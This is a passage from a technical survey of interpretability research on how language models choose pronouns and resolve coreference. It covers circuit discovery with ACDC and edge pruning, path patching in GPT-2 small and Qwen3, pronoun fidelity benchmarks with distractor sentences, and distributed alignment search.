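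Haklay and colleagues didn't analyse which heads the circuits contain, so it is still unknown whether Llama-3-8B first marks the candidates and then attends to one of them, as ALBERT appears to do, or gathers the evidence at the last word of the prompt.

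## Choosing "he" or "she" after a name: a circuit in GPT-2 small

In Winograd sentences, a model must choose between two candidate antecedents. Writing "he" after a sentence about Dave is much easier. For this task, researchers have traced the information from the name to the pronoun, component by component, in a left-to-right model.

*Identifying a Preliminary Circuit for Predicting Gendered Pronouns in GPT-2 Small* (Mathwin and Corlouer, 2023) used prompts such as "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", which the model should continue with "he", or with "she" if "Sarah" replaces "Dave". GPT-2 small is an early OpenAI model with 117 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 heads, tiny by current standards. Mathwin and Corlouer did the work in a weekend research competition, using an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic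 Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the algorithm, applies it to 100 of these prompts and presents the resulting circuit.

### How ACDC removes connections

ACDC treats the model as a graph. The nodes are the MLPs and the attention heads, with each head's query, key and value as separate nodes. An edge connects a component to any later component that reads its output from the residual stream. The graph for GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges, and more if it also separates token positions, as it did for the pronoun prompts.

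Each prompt needs a counterpart without the relevant information, in this case "That person is a really great friend, isn't". To remove an edge, ACDC gives the receiving component what the sending component produced for the counterpart prompt. If the edge carried Dave's gender, the receiver no longer gets it.

The algorithm starts at the model's output and works back towards the input. At each component it removes one incoming edge at a time and checks how much the predictions change. The measure is the KL divergence between the full model's probabilities $P$ and the reduced graph's probabilities $Q$, summed over possible next words $w$:

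$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_w P(w) \log \frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

The divergence is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical. If removing the edge raises the divergence by less than a threshold $\tau$, ACDC leaves the edge out permanently. Otherwise, ACDC puts it back.

Suppose the full model gives "he" 90% and "she" 10%, and the reduced graph still gives the same split. If removing an edge changes the split to 85% and 15%, the divergence rises to about 0.011. Conmy and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.05 for the pronoun task, so ACDC would discard this edge. If removing the edge changed the split to 70% and 30% instead, the divergence would rise to about 0.116, and ACDC would keep it.

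A higher threshold gives a smaller but less accurate circuit. In another task, a four-layer model completes the documentation of a Python function. Raising $\tau$ there from 0.005 to 0.095 cut the circuit from 258 edges to 34 but raised the divergence from 0.33 to 1.2. Small losses can also add up, because ACDC compares each removal with the graph left by earlier removals. A hundred removals that each raised the divergence by 0.01 would all pass the test and together raise it by 1.

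The main circuit that Mathwin and Corlouer found achieved 65% of the full model's performance. They also found one that outperformed the full model, which is possible if the discarded edges had been reducing the model's preference for the correct pronoun.

### From the name to "is" to the pronoun

Labels for GPT-2's heads count from 0, so head 4.3 is head 3 in layer 4. The circuit that Conmy and colleagues describe runs as follows (GPT-2 splits "isn't" into "isn" and "'t"):

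| Position | Components | Role |
|---|---|---|
| "Dave" | head 0.4 and MLP 0, then later MLPs, mainly 3 and 5 | process the name, presumably including its gender |
| "is" | heads 4.3 and 6.0 | attend to the name and copy information about it |
| "is" | MLP 7 | processes the copied information |
| "'t" | heads 9.7 and 10.9 | attend to "is" and raise the score of the right pronoun |

MLPs 10 and 11 have the largest direct effect on the output. MLP 7 at "is" has more incoming edges than any other node in the circuit. Mathwin and Corlouer found that the heads' attention in normal runs matched this description. Their path patching experiments also supported the importance of the route through "is".

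Heads 4.3 and 6.0 add information about Dave to the vector at "is" in layers 4 and 6. Heads 9.7 and 10.9 can then get this information in layers 9 and 10 by attending to "is", so they don't need to attend to "Dave".

Training may favour storing the information at "is" because knowing who the subject is also helps the model predict the word after "is". This explanation is untested, but ALBERT also gathers information at neutral tokens such as commas. Conmy and colleagues note that saliency maps, which rate how much each input word affects the output, couldn't have revealed the role of MLP 7 at "is".

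The counterpart prompt is a weakness of the experiment because "That person" lacks a name as well as a gender, so the circuit may include components that merely detect a name. One of the competition's judges suspected that a significant part of the circuit recognises that the sentence contains a name and that a pronoun comes next. The judge would have used a name of the opposite gender as the counterpart. Replacing "Dave" with "Sarah" would leave name detection intact, so ACDC could discard edges that serve only that purpose.

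### Copying a name instead of its gender

GPT-2 small handles a related task differently. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the model should write "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification, and GPT-2 small prefers the right name in 99.3% of cases. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads, which works in three main steps:

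1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has occurred before.
2. At the end of the prompt, S-inhibition heads (S for subject) pick up this signal and change the queries of later heads, steering their attention away from "John".
3. Name mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

The name mover heads give the correct name 59% of their attention on average. To test whether they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues took the vector at a name after the first MLP, passed it through a head's value and output matrices, and checked whether the name was among the five tokens with the highest scores. The name was in the top five more than 95% of the time for each of the three name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

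Copying works here because the answer is already in the prompt. In the pronoun task it would give "isn't Dave", so the model has to turn a name into a gender and a gender into "he". This may be why MLPs matter more in the pronoun circuit, as Conmy and colleagues observed. The two circuits also end in different heads, since the name movers are 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. (The pronoun selection heads in Qwen3, a much newer model, do attend to the antecedent.)

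Some attention heads serve more than one task. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found the name-copying circuit again in the larger GPT-2 medium. About 78% of the circuit's most important heads also helped the model name the colour of an object mentioned earlier, another task in which the model copies one of several options from the text.

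### Agreement without a choice of antecedent

Each prompt about Dave mentions only one person. A model could therefore find any name in the text, look up its gender and write the matching pronoun, without representing whom the pronoun refers to. *Beyond Components* (2025), which reuses these prompts, overstates the task by describing it as a test of pronoun resolution.

Slightly different prompts would require more. In "So Dave's sister is a really great friend, isn't", the only name suggests "he", but the correct pronoun is "she". In "So Mary, who knows Dave, is a really great friend, isn't", the model has to distinguish between two people. Wang and colleagues' prompts contain two candidates, but the model can find the answer from the repetition of "John", so they don't test pronouns or coreference in general either.

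In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) varied the subject of the tag question, using prompts such as "Mary is nice, isn't", "The woman is nice, isn't" and "The sister is nice, isn't". They also included tasks without pronouns, such as completing "Mary identifies as" with "female". For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that recovered at least 80% of the model's behaviour, then ran that circuit on the other tasks.

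In Llama-3.1-8B, circuits found using prompts with names recovered the least performance on other tasks, and circuits found using prompts with nouns like "sister" recovered the most. Part of a name circuit may therefore serve only to look up the name's gender. Veloso and Schütze suggest that the noun circuits did better because their prompts were more varied. If so, the result is weaker evidence about names.

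The circuits also differed between models. In the middle layers, the edges shared by all the tasks mostly involved attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B but mostly connected MLPs to each other in Olmo-7B. Newer models may therefore not use the same route as GPT-2 small.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, returned to the pronoun task with a different search method. They rebuilt the prompts using the 1,000 most popular baby names for each gender and tested the circuits on 378 prompts that they hadn't used in the search. Instead of testing edges one by one, edge pruning gives each edge a weight $z$ between 0 and 1 and passes on the mixture

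$$z\,y + (1 - z)\,\tilde{y}$$

where $y$ is the sender's output for the normal prompt and $\tilde{y}$ its output for the counterpart. Training adjusts all the weights together, keeping the predictions close to the full model's while pushing as many weights as possible towards 0. At the end, each weight becomes exactly 0 or 1. The counterparts came from putting another example's name into the same sentence, which partly answers the judge's objection.

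On the pronoun task, edge pruning did about as well as ACDC when the circuits kept many edges and slightly better when they kept few. On indirect object identification with varied sentences, it matched ACDC with 2.65 times fewer edges. Bhaskar and colleagues think the pronoun task is simple enough for cruder methods because the model only has to choose between "he" and "she". The results confirm that a small part of GPT-2 small can choose the pronoun for a wide range of names. They don't show whether information about gender passes through "is", because they measure only how well the circuits reproduce the output.

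Two circuits can reproduce the same output while sharing few edges. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for a circuit in GPT-2 small, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges. On indirect object identification, both circuits produced the right name every time with all other edges set to zero. They had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, compared with about 46 expected for two random selections of those sizes.

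The closest task to the Dave prompts that Chen and colleagues tested is gender agreement in reflexives, such as choosing "herself" rather than "himself" for a woman. Two circuits for this task scored 96.0% and 95.3% but shared only 6.2% of their combined edges. Of the 5,791 edges that appeared in at least one of 20 circuits for the task, 15 appeared in all of them. The overlap in components was higher, at 62%, but each circuit involved most of the model's components, so chance would give about 52%.

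ACDC's results also depend on the arbitrary order in which it goes through the heads within a layer. When Chen and colleagues changed that order, ACDC found different circuits for indirect object identification at the same threshold. The circuits had 353 edges on average, and 174 edges were in all of them. Redundancy can cause this, as Conmy and colleagues showed with a toy model in which either of two heads can do the task alone. ACDC removes the head it tests first, because the other still does the task, and then has to keep the other. The published pronoun circuit could be missing a second route for the same reason.

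The circuit found can also depend on the wording of the prompts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites work in which different sentence templates for indirect object identification led to systematically different circuits. The prompts about Dave all end in the same kind of tag question, so a circuit for "he" in ordinary prose could be different.

The pronoun circuit may be less arbitrary than the most extreme of these examples, because the circuit ACDC found had to match the full model's probabilities. When Chen and colleagues used edge pruning, the overlap between two circuits was as low as 6.4% if the circuits only had to produce the right name, but never below 34% if they had to match the full model's probabilities.

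A circuit that works in isolation may also work differently from the full model. Chen and colleagues found a circuit with three edges, which run from the input to MLP 0, from there to the values of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. By itself, it chose the right name 86.7% of the time. Wang and colleagues had found that head 10.7 normally makes the right answer less likely, because it lowers the score of whatever name it attends to. In the three-edge circuit, the head's queries and keys receive no input, so it presumably spreads its attention evenly. Because "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, the head would lower John's score more, and the circuit would choose "Mary".

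Chen and colleagues argue that the alternative circuits are all active in normal operation. They report that removing any two of the three edges from the full model lowers its accuracy to about 31%, so these edges seem to matter there. But the example shows why a circuit's score alone is weak evidence of how the full model reaches its answer. For the route through "is", the attention patterns and path patching in the otherwise intact model are better evidence. A more direct test would copy only the vector at "is" after layer 7 from a prompt about Sarah into the same prompt about Dave, and check whether "he" becomes "she". If it didn't, enough information about Dave's gender to produce "he" must reach the end of the prompt by another route.

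## Singular or plural: a circuit in Qwen3

The prompts about Dave mention only one person, so GPT-2 small can pick a pronoun without choosing an antecedent. Dang and colleagues used prompts with more than one possible antecedent. In "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at", the next word can be "them", for both women, or "her", for one of them. To write "them", a model has to treat two people as a group, at least in effect.

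They looked for the attention heads behind this choice in three left-to-right models: Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-1.7B and GPT2-medium. Alibaba released the open Qwen3 family in 2025, so the two Qwen models are much newer than GPT-2, though still small. Most of the results concern Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers with 16 heads each.

### Mary and her sister, Mary and her bike

Patching requires pairing each prompt with one that has the same structure and length but a different expected pronoun. Dang and colleagues replaced the second person with an object, as in "When John saw Mary and her bike, he waved at", where "her" is the natural continuation. They generated 300 prompts of each kind, randomized the genders and chose verbs that don't suit objects, such as "laughed at" and "nodded at". Of the prompts about two people, they used only those for which the model predicted the plural pronoun.

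Before patching anything, they measured what influences the choice, using about 350 prompts. The outcome was the probability of the plural pronoun minus that of the singular one. Their regression coefficients imply these average differences when the second person's gender differs from Mary's:

| Second item | Joined by "and" | Joined by "with" |
|---|---|---|
| A name ("David") | +0.33 | −0.34 |
| A relative ("her brother") | +0.13 | −0.46 |
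| An object ("her bike") | −0.53 | −0.63 |

The plural pronoun wins only when "and" joins two people, and it does better with two names than with a name and a relative.

People show similar preferences. Çokal, Filik and colleagues recount in *Anaphoric reference to mereological entities* that readers find "he" harder to process than "they" after "John and Mary were baking a cake". After "John was baking a cake with Mary", readers presumably have to form the group when they reach "they". In *Constraints on the formation of plural reference objects*, Moxey, Sanford and colleagues (2004) found that people wrote fewer plural continuations when one character was named and the other was described only by role, but found no sign that plural pronouns were harder to read in these cases. A low probability of "them" is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't grouped two people.

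People don't wave at bikes, so in the bike prompts a model could also avoid "them" because of the verb, even if it groups Mary with her bike. Changing "and" to "with" is a cleaner comparison because it keeps the verb and both people.

### Path patching and the measure of its effect

Replacing one head's output with its output from another prompt can change every later component that uses it. The result measures the head's total effect but doesn't show which path the effect took. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced in their work on indirect objects, sends the replacement only along a chosen path. The component at the end of that path receives the output from the other prompt, while all other components still receive the original.

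Suppose head A writes 1 for the first prompt and 0 for the second. A later head B writes twice what it reads from A, and the output is the sum of what both heads write. For the first prompt the output is 1 + 2 = 3. Three patches are possible:

- An ordinary patch sets A to 0, so B also writes 0 and the output falls by 3.
- A patch on the path from A to the output leaves B reading the original 1, so the output falls by 1.
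- A patch on the path from A to B leaves A's own contribution in place, so the output falls by 2.

In Wang and colleagues' version of the method, a path counts as direct even if it runs through MLPs, as long as it avoids other attention heads. Dang and colleagues describe their own procedure once as restoring the components after the patched one and once as restoring those before it. Only restoring the later components isolates a direct effect. They cite Wang and colleagues for the method, so the second description is probably a slip.

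Their measure is the percentage change in the probability of the plural pronoun:

$$M = \frac{P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}}{P_{\text{before}}} \times 100$$

If a patch lowers the probability of "them" from 0.40 to 0.30, $M$ is −25%. A negative $M$ means the patched component had been supporting the plural.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) advises against relying on probabilities, because components add to logits and the same change in a logit can have very different effects on a probability. For example, a patch that lowers the logit of "them" by 1 and leaves all other logits unchanged reduces a probability of 0.90 to 0.77, an $M$ of −15%, but one of 0.40 to 0.20, an $M$ of −51%. $M$ also doesn't show which word gained probability. It could be "her", which would be a change of antecedent, or "the", which might have nothing to do with pronouns.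 The logit of "them" minus that of "her" would have avoided both problems.

### Three groups of heads

Patches had a considerable effect at only two positions, the last word of the prompt and the word that differed between the prompts. Dang and colleagues combined these patches with attention patterns to assign roles to four heads in Qwen3-1.7B. (L23H12 means layer 23, head 12.)

| Heads | Proposed role | Attention pattern |
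|---|---|---|
| L23H12, L23H13 | pronoun selection | from the final "at" to "Mary" and "sister" |
| L17H9 | plurality formation | from the final "at" to all of "Mary and her sister" |
| L13H6 | pronoun interpretation | from "her" to "Mary" and from "he" to "John" |

The causal evidence is strongest for the selection heads. When Dang and colleagues path patched the attention part of each layer, only layer 23 affected the output directly, and patching heads 12 and 13 there had the largest effect. In the prompts about two people, these heads attend from "at" to both people, and more to the second. When the second item is a bike instead of a person, they attend to Mary.

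The more a head attended to the second item compared with the first, the more the model favoured the plural pronoun, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.77 for the two heads. Dang and colleagues pooled the sister prompts and the bike prompts, which makes these correlations less informative than they look. If the sister prompts have both more attention on the second item and a more probable "them", the pooled correlation will be high even if attention and pronoun preference are unrelated within each set.

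The two heads may also not be independent. The 16 heads in each Qwen3 layer share 8 sets of keys and values. Heads 12 and 13 are neighbours, so they presumably use the same set, and a patch to one of its keys or values would then affect both heads.

### Why the keys and values matter but the query doesn't

A selection head's query comes from the last word, "at", and its keys and values come from the words it can attend to. Dang and colleagues patched these separately. Replacing the query at "at" with the one from the bike prompt had no effect on the prediction, but replacing either the key or the value at "sister" with the one from "bike" sharply lowered the probability of "them".

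So the head's query seems to be much the same in both prompts, and the difference comes from the keys and values. The key at "sister" attracts attention that the key at "bike" doesn't, and the value at "sister" raises the probability of "them". The information that determines the choice of pronoun is therefore already at the second item by layer 23. In GPT-2 small, by contrast, earlier heads control where the name mover heads attend by changing their queries.

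The query may still be essential. Patching can detect only what differs between the two prompts, as Heimersheim and Nanda stress. If the query at "at" means something like "find whoever John could wave at", it is the same in both prompts. Swapping it would then change nothing, even though the head couldn't work without it.

The results of patching the key and value also have a simpler explanation than a representation of a group. Everything before "sister" and "bike" is identical in the two prompts, so the vectors at these words differ only because the words do, and only "sister" denotes a person. A head that attended to every person John could wave at, and raised the score of "them" whenever there were two, would produce the same results. Patching the key and value at "sister" from "Mary with her sister" would be a better test, because the word stays the same and only its relation to Mary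 changes. Dang and colleagues built prompts with "with" for patching, but the formula they give for the value patches uses the bike prompts.

A vector at "sister" could plausibly represent the pair. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave descriptions of eight characters, each with a trait such as "brave" or "patient", to the much larger Qwen3-32B and trained probes on the vectors at the ends of sentences. At the end of a sentence about one character, the probes could read both that character's trait and the previous character's, along largely separate directions. The model used the stored information about the previous character for judgements about neighbours, such as whether their traits conflict, but not for questions about a single character. Deciding whether Mary and her sister belong together is also a judgement about neighbours. However, each description was four sentences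 long, and the study didn't test pronouns.

### How the plural signal reaches the selection heads

Dang and colleagues next used path patching on earlier heads to find which ones influence the value at "sister" that the selection heads read. Heads in layers 15, 17, 19 and 21 did, and L17H9 had the strongest effect. The name "plurality formation" comes from its attention pattern. From the final "at", it attends to the whole phrase "Mary and her sister", with slightly more weight on "and" and "sister". It covers only part of the phrase in the prompts where the model does not prefer a plural pronoun. In the bike prompt, it attends only as far as "her", and when "with" replaces "and", it attends to "Mary" and "with" but hardly at all to the second person.

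The attention pattern and the patch concern different positions, though. The patch shows that L17H9 affects the value at "sister" through what it writes there, while the attention pattern describes what the head gathers at the word "at", several words later. In a left-to-right model, a head's output at "at" cannot change the vector at "sister". That output could influence the selection heads' query, but patching the query had no effect.

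There is therefore causal evidence that L17H9 passes something to the selection heads, and an attention pattern that looks like group recognition, but no evidence yet connects the two. The head's attention from "sister" to "Mary" and "and" would be more relevant.

L13H6, the interpretation head, attends from each pronoun to its antecedent, as the best coreference head in BERT does. When Dang and colleagues added "them" to the end of the prompt, L13H6 attended from that word to the whole phrase, most strongly to "and" and "sister". They estimate the head's effect at around 25% of the probability difference, and describe the head as a map of coreference that may not play a direct role in predicting the pronoun.

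The 25% can't come from the link between "her" and "Mary". "Her" comes before "sister", so the head's output at "her" is the same in the sister and bike prompts, and swapping it does nothing. "He" comes later, but patches there had no considerable effect. The effect must arise at the word that differs between the prompts or at the last word, where the head may be doing something other than linking pronouns. The evidence that L13H6 tracks coreference is therefore observational, like the evidence for the BERT head. To test this causally, researchers could redirect the head's attention from "her" to another woman in the text and check whether the model then treats the sister as that woman's.

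### Tests of the whole circuit

All these patches put information from a prompt that discourages "them" into the sister prompt and check whether "them" becomes less likely. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising and explain that it tests whether a component is necessary. Noising can miss components that back each other up, as with ALBERT's heads. The reverse, denoising, would put information from the sister prompt into the bike prompt and check whether "them" becomes likely. This tests whether the patched component is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

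Dang and colleagues do not report denoising or a run with only the circuit intact. Wang and colleagues ran the second test on the circuit for indirect objects. The circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name when they replaced the attention heads outside it with their average outputs. They also found that removing all the name mover heads reduced the preference by only 5%, because backup heads took over. Similar backups for the selection heads in Qwen3 would be easy to miss.

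A convincing explanation of what heads do can also leave most of a behaviour unexplained. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to test complete hypotheses. They run the original text through the paths that matter under the hypothesis and a different text through all the others, then measure how far the result differs from the full model's. They tested induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding its earlier occurrence and are among the best understood heads in language models. In a two-layer model, the standard account of these heads explained only 28% of their effect on the model's predictions. Adding paths that carry information about the current and previous words raised this to 49%. The equivalent figure for the plural circuit is unknown.

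Dang and colleagues also didn't investigate what a late MLP in Qwen3 does, although patching it strongly affected the probability of the plural pronoun. Perhaps it turns "two people" into "them", a step that attention heads may not be able to do alone. In GPT-2 small, MLPs had the largest direct effect on the choice between "he" and "she".

The prompts are also narrow. Dang and colleagues tried one other template, "Yesterday, John saw Mary and her sister and waved at", and found the same attention patterns, but they don't report patching results for it. The smaller Qwen3 model has heads with all three patterns. For GPT2-medium, they show selection and formation heads but no interpretation head. They say they aimed to understand the heads' functions rather than extract a complete circuit, and that the heads may not be specific to coreference. "Circuit" therefore overstates what they found,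 which is better described as a pair of selection heads with good causal support, plus plausible but incomplete accounts of two heads that influence the outcome.

### Plurals without a single phrase

In the prompts that call for "them", "and" always joins the two antecedents in one phrase. In "John came to the shop with Mary. They bought some milk", the antecedents of "they" are "John" and "Mary", which are in different parts of the first sentence and are called split antecedents. Split antecedents account for about 2% of references back to earlier expressions in one annotated corpus, according to *Free the Plural* (2020). OntoNotes doesn't mark split antecedents, so the tests of BERT's attention heads and the probes for antecedents, which used that corpus, couldn't cover them.

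Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Ambiguous Plural Reference?*, studied such sentences without looking inside the models. They compared pairs of people with similar roles, such as a waiter and a waitress, with pairs like a waiter and a customer, using 24 prompts of each type. Qwen2.5-7B gave these average probabilities for the first word of the next sentence:

| Example | "They" | "He" or "she" |
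|---|---|---|
| The waiter and the waitress were in the restaurant. | 15.1% | 0.3% |
| The waiter was in the restaurant with the waitress. | 12.5% | 2.2% |
| The waiter and the customer were in the restaurant. | 7.5% | 0.3% |
| The waiter was in the restaurant with the customer. | 8.8% | 3.9% |

Similar roles made "they" more likely in Qwen3, as they do for people, and also in Llama-3.1-8B and Aya-Expanse-8B. More surprisingly, for the waiter and the customer, "with" made a singular pronoun more likely without making "they" less likely in all three models. The regression for the circuit used only the difference between the two probabilities, so it can't show whether "with" lowers the probability of the plural or only raises that of the singular. If these models can still group people joined by "with", they may do it through a mechanism that the "and" prompts don't reveal.

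### When "it" could mean three things

Two objects can also combine into one. After "The engineer attached the engine to the boxcar and sent", the next word could be "them", for both objects, or "it", for the engine, the boxcar or the train they now form. Çokal and colleagues found in three experiments that people treat the train as a possible antecedent and as more prominent than its parts, even though the text never mentions a train. If the engineer detaches the engine from the boxcar instead, there is no new train to refer to.

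Dang and colleagues tested this in the 2025 study with 44 pairs of sentences. People use "it" more after "attached" than after "detached", but the models' preference for "it" over "them" was stronger after "detached". In Qwen2.5-7B, "it" had a probability of 36% after "attached" and 51% after "detached". (For the other two models, the published probabilities are identical to those from an unrelated baseline experiment, so one set must be wrong.)

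The result changed when the prompt ended in "sent the", which forces the model to name the object. After "attached", Qwen2.5-7B gave the whole object, such as the train, a probability of 19% and the likelier of the two parts 6%. After "detached", the whole got 5% and the likelier part 21%. The model therefore responds to whether the parts have been joined, though its use of "it" doesn't reflect this the way people's does. The contrast may be larger than usual, because Dang and colleagues kept only sentences for which the whole object was among the 15 likeliest next words.

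These sentences would also suit a patching experiment. Replacing "attached" with "detached" changes whether a combined object exists but keeps both nouns, so an effect at "boxcar" couldn't come from a change of noun, as it could with "sister" and "bike".

Dang and colleagues also asked two of the models about the ambiguity of "it" in four ways, and the answers depended heavily on the question:

- Asked to list every possible referent, Aya-Expanse-8B consistently named just one of the parts. Qwen2.5-7B named both parts in half of the cases. Both rarely mentioned the whole.
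- Given a multiple-choice question, the models usually picked the first object and almost never the option that any of the objects would do.
- Asked whether "it" could refer to the train, they said yes in about 60% of cases after "attached". Aya-Expanse-8B said so about as often after "detached".
- Asked whether "it" was ambiguous, they said yes every time. On clear sentences, they correctly said no in 97.7% of cases, so they weren't just agreeing with the question.

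So the models can recognise the ambiguity when someone points it out, but they usually pick one antecedent when asked what "it" refers to. *Correct-Detect* (Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trade-off for pronouns that refer to people. Models could resolve the pronouns or detect ambiguity with minimal prompting, but couldn't do both at once. Picking one antecedent isn't always a failure, since people often do the same without noticing that a pronoun is ambiguous. Dang and colleagues didn't put their four questions to human participants. The two models they questioned date from 2024 and have only 7 to 8 billion parameters, so current chatbots may well answer more consistently.

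## Two people, two pronouns: binding, recency and stereotype

In the prompts about Dave and Mary, the names suggest which pronoun to use. An occupation such as "technician" doesn't, so a model can determine a particular technician's pronoun only from the text. If the text then mentions someone with a different pronoun, the model also has to match each pronoun to the right person.

Gautam, Bingert and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs*, call this ability pronoun fidelity and built a large test for it. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, looked for the mechanisms behind the results. They give this example:

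| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Introduction | The technician thought that they had been having a bad day. |
| Distractor | The customer felt energetic; she had slept deeply. |
| Task | The technician said that ___ had completed the repair. |

The right answer is "they", the technician's pronoun in the introduction. A model that repeats the latest pronoun writes "she", and one that relies on a stereotype about technicians writes "he", so a wrong answer is a clue to its cause. The task combines interpretation and production, because the model has to connect the first "they" to the technician and later write the same pronoun.

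### What one extra sentence does

RUFF, a test set by Gautam and colleagues, has over five million short texts about 60 occupations. It uses the pronouns "he", "she", singular "they" and the newer gender-neutral "xe", each in three grammatical cases. Each text has zero to five distractor sentences about one other person. For most models, they filled the blank in each text with each of the four pronouns and counted the most probable version as the model's answer, so random guessing would score 25%. One author and one annotator each got 99.8% of 600 texts right.

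Researchers tested 37 models with 11 million to 70 billion parameters. With no distractor sentences, the best model scored 95%. Adding one lowered accuracy by 34 percentage points on average. Left-to-right models got steadily worse as distractors were added, and Llama-2-70B scored only 37% with five. Masked models did worst with one distractor and partly recovered as more were added. MosaicBERT, with 137 million parameters, still scored 87% with five.

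Gautam and colleagues suggest that reading in both directions helps a model relate the two mentions of the technician, and that training on next-word prediction favours recent words. They didn't test either explanation. They also point out that the first pronoun in a RUFF text is always the right one, so a model could do well by repeating it without representing whose it is. Extra distractors don't change which pronoun comes first, so this shortcut might help explain why masked models recover.

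To find out why models fail, the researchers looked at errors in which the distractor's pronoun differed from the one the model prefers when it sees only the task sentence. In 74% to 93% of these errors, the model chose one of those two pronouns. In left-to-right models, the share of errors that repeated the distractor's pronoun rose with the number of distractors, to just under 85%. Masked models increasingly chose the pronoun they prefer without context.

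All 37 models date from 2023 or earlier. Trinley and colleagues tested newer ones with a multiple-choice prompt that offers "he", "she" and "they", so guessing would score about 33%:

| Model | No distractor | One distractor |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 55.4% | 42.8% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 69.6% | 46.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.4% | 43.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.2% | 51.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93.6% | 80.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 90.4% | 48.8% |
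| Qwen2.5-72B | 93.2% | 82.0% |

The drop is smaller in some of these models, but it persists in all of them. Size doesn't explain the differences well, since the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model did far better with a distractor than the 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

### Distraction when the noun gives the answer

The English results don't show whether a distractor stops the model from retrieving the technician's pronoun or makes it favor another pronoun even though it could still retrieve the technician's. German helps separate these possibilities. In "die Tierärztin" (the female vet), both the article and the noun mark gender, so the task sentence alone is enough to choose "sie" (she) over "er" (he), even if the model has lost all the earlier text.

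In *GRUFF*, Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam (2026) built a German version of the test with over seven million texts and ran it on four masked and three left-to-right models. With only the task sentence, the models almost always chose "er" and "sie" correctly, but distractors sharply lowered accuracy for these pronouns too. Averaged over zero to five distractors, the models got 66.5% of the "er" texts and 63.2% of the "sie" texts right. Depending on the model and the number of distractors, 57% to 95% of errors repeated the distractor's pronoun.

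The noun just before the blank still gave the answer, so losing the earlier sentence can't be the whole explanation. A recent pronoun seems to sway the model even when there is good evidence for a different one. Stereotypes had less influence. Mewes and colleagues ranked occupations by how often each model wrongly used "er" or "sie" for them, and within a model the rankings for different grammatical cases weren't significantly correlated. A model with one stable stereotype for each occupation should have produced similar rankings across cases.

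### Does reasoning in writing help?

A model that reasons in writing could note that the technician's pronoun is "they" before answering. In *Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models*, Gautam (2026) compared six open models with versions that DeepSeek had further trained on reasoning texts, mostly about mathematics, code and logic. Across six datasets of pronoun tasks, accuracy rose by 31% in relative terms. But on RUFF with one distractor, the retrained models did only slightly better than choosing at random between the two people's pronouns.

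Part of the gain came from following instructions better. Five of the six original models had no instruction training, and some of their answers weren't pronouns. The sixth, Llama-3.3-70B, had it, and got worse on RUFF without distractors after learning to reason. Among the Qwen models, ordinary instruction training helped pronoun fidelity more than training on the reasoning texts did. Gautam also read the reasoning behind 116 answers that had changed from wrong to right and found it plausible in 78% of cases, although some of the models' reasoning relied on gender stereotypes.

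The newest models in any of these studies date from the first half of 2025, and the reasoning models were small copies of a larger one. Current models may well do much better, so the results are better evidence of how a model can fail than of how often chatbots fail now.

### Three hypotheses about the mechanism

Trinley and colleagues turned the three possible answers into hypotheses about what happens inside a model:

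- **Group binding:** the model stores "technician" and "they" as a unit and retrieves the pronoun when the technician comes up again.
- **Recency:** the model repeats the latest pronoun in the story.
- **Stereotype:** the model uses the pronoun it associates with the occupation, whatever the story says.

They define a model's stereotype as the pronoun it prefers when it sees the task sentence without the story. For some models, this is little more than a default to "he". OLMo-2-1B prefers "he" for all 60 occupations, and Qwen2.5-7B does so for every occupation except nurse.

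### Distributed alignment search, step by step

Ordinary activation patching replaces a whole vector, and with it everything the vector contains. Testing one of the three hypotheses requires replacing only the part that carries, say, the latest pronoun. That part may not correspond to particular entries of the vector, because a network can spread one piece of information over many entries. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, deals with this by rotating the vector first. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method as activation patching in a transformed basis. It has four steps:

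1. Run the model on a base text and a source text, and take the vector at the same position and layer from each.
2. Multiply both vectors by a rotation matrix $R$.
3. Replace some entries of the rotated base vector with the matching entries of the rotated source vector.
4. Rotate the result back, put it into the base run and read the model's answer.

With $m$ as a list that has a 1 for each entry to replace and a 0 for the others, the new vector is

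$$h' = R^{-1}\big((1-m)\circ R\,h_{\text{base}} + m\circ R\,h_{\text{source}}\big)$$

where $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry. The directions that correspond to the replaced entries form a subspace of the original vector space.

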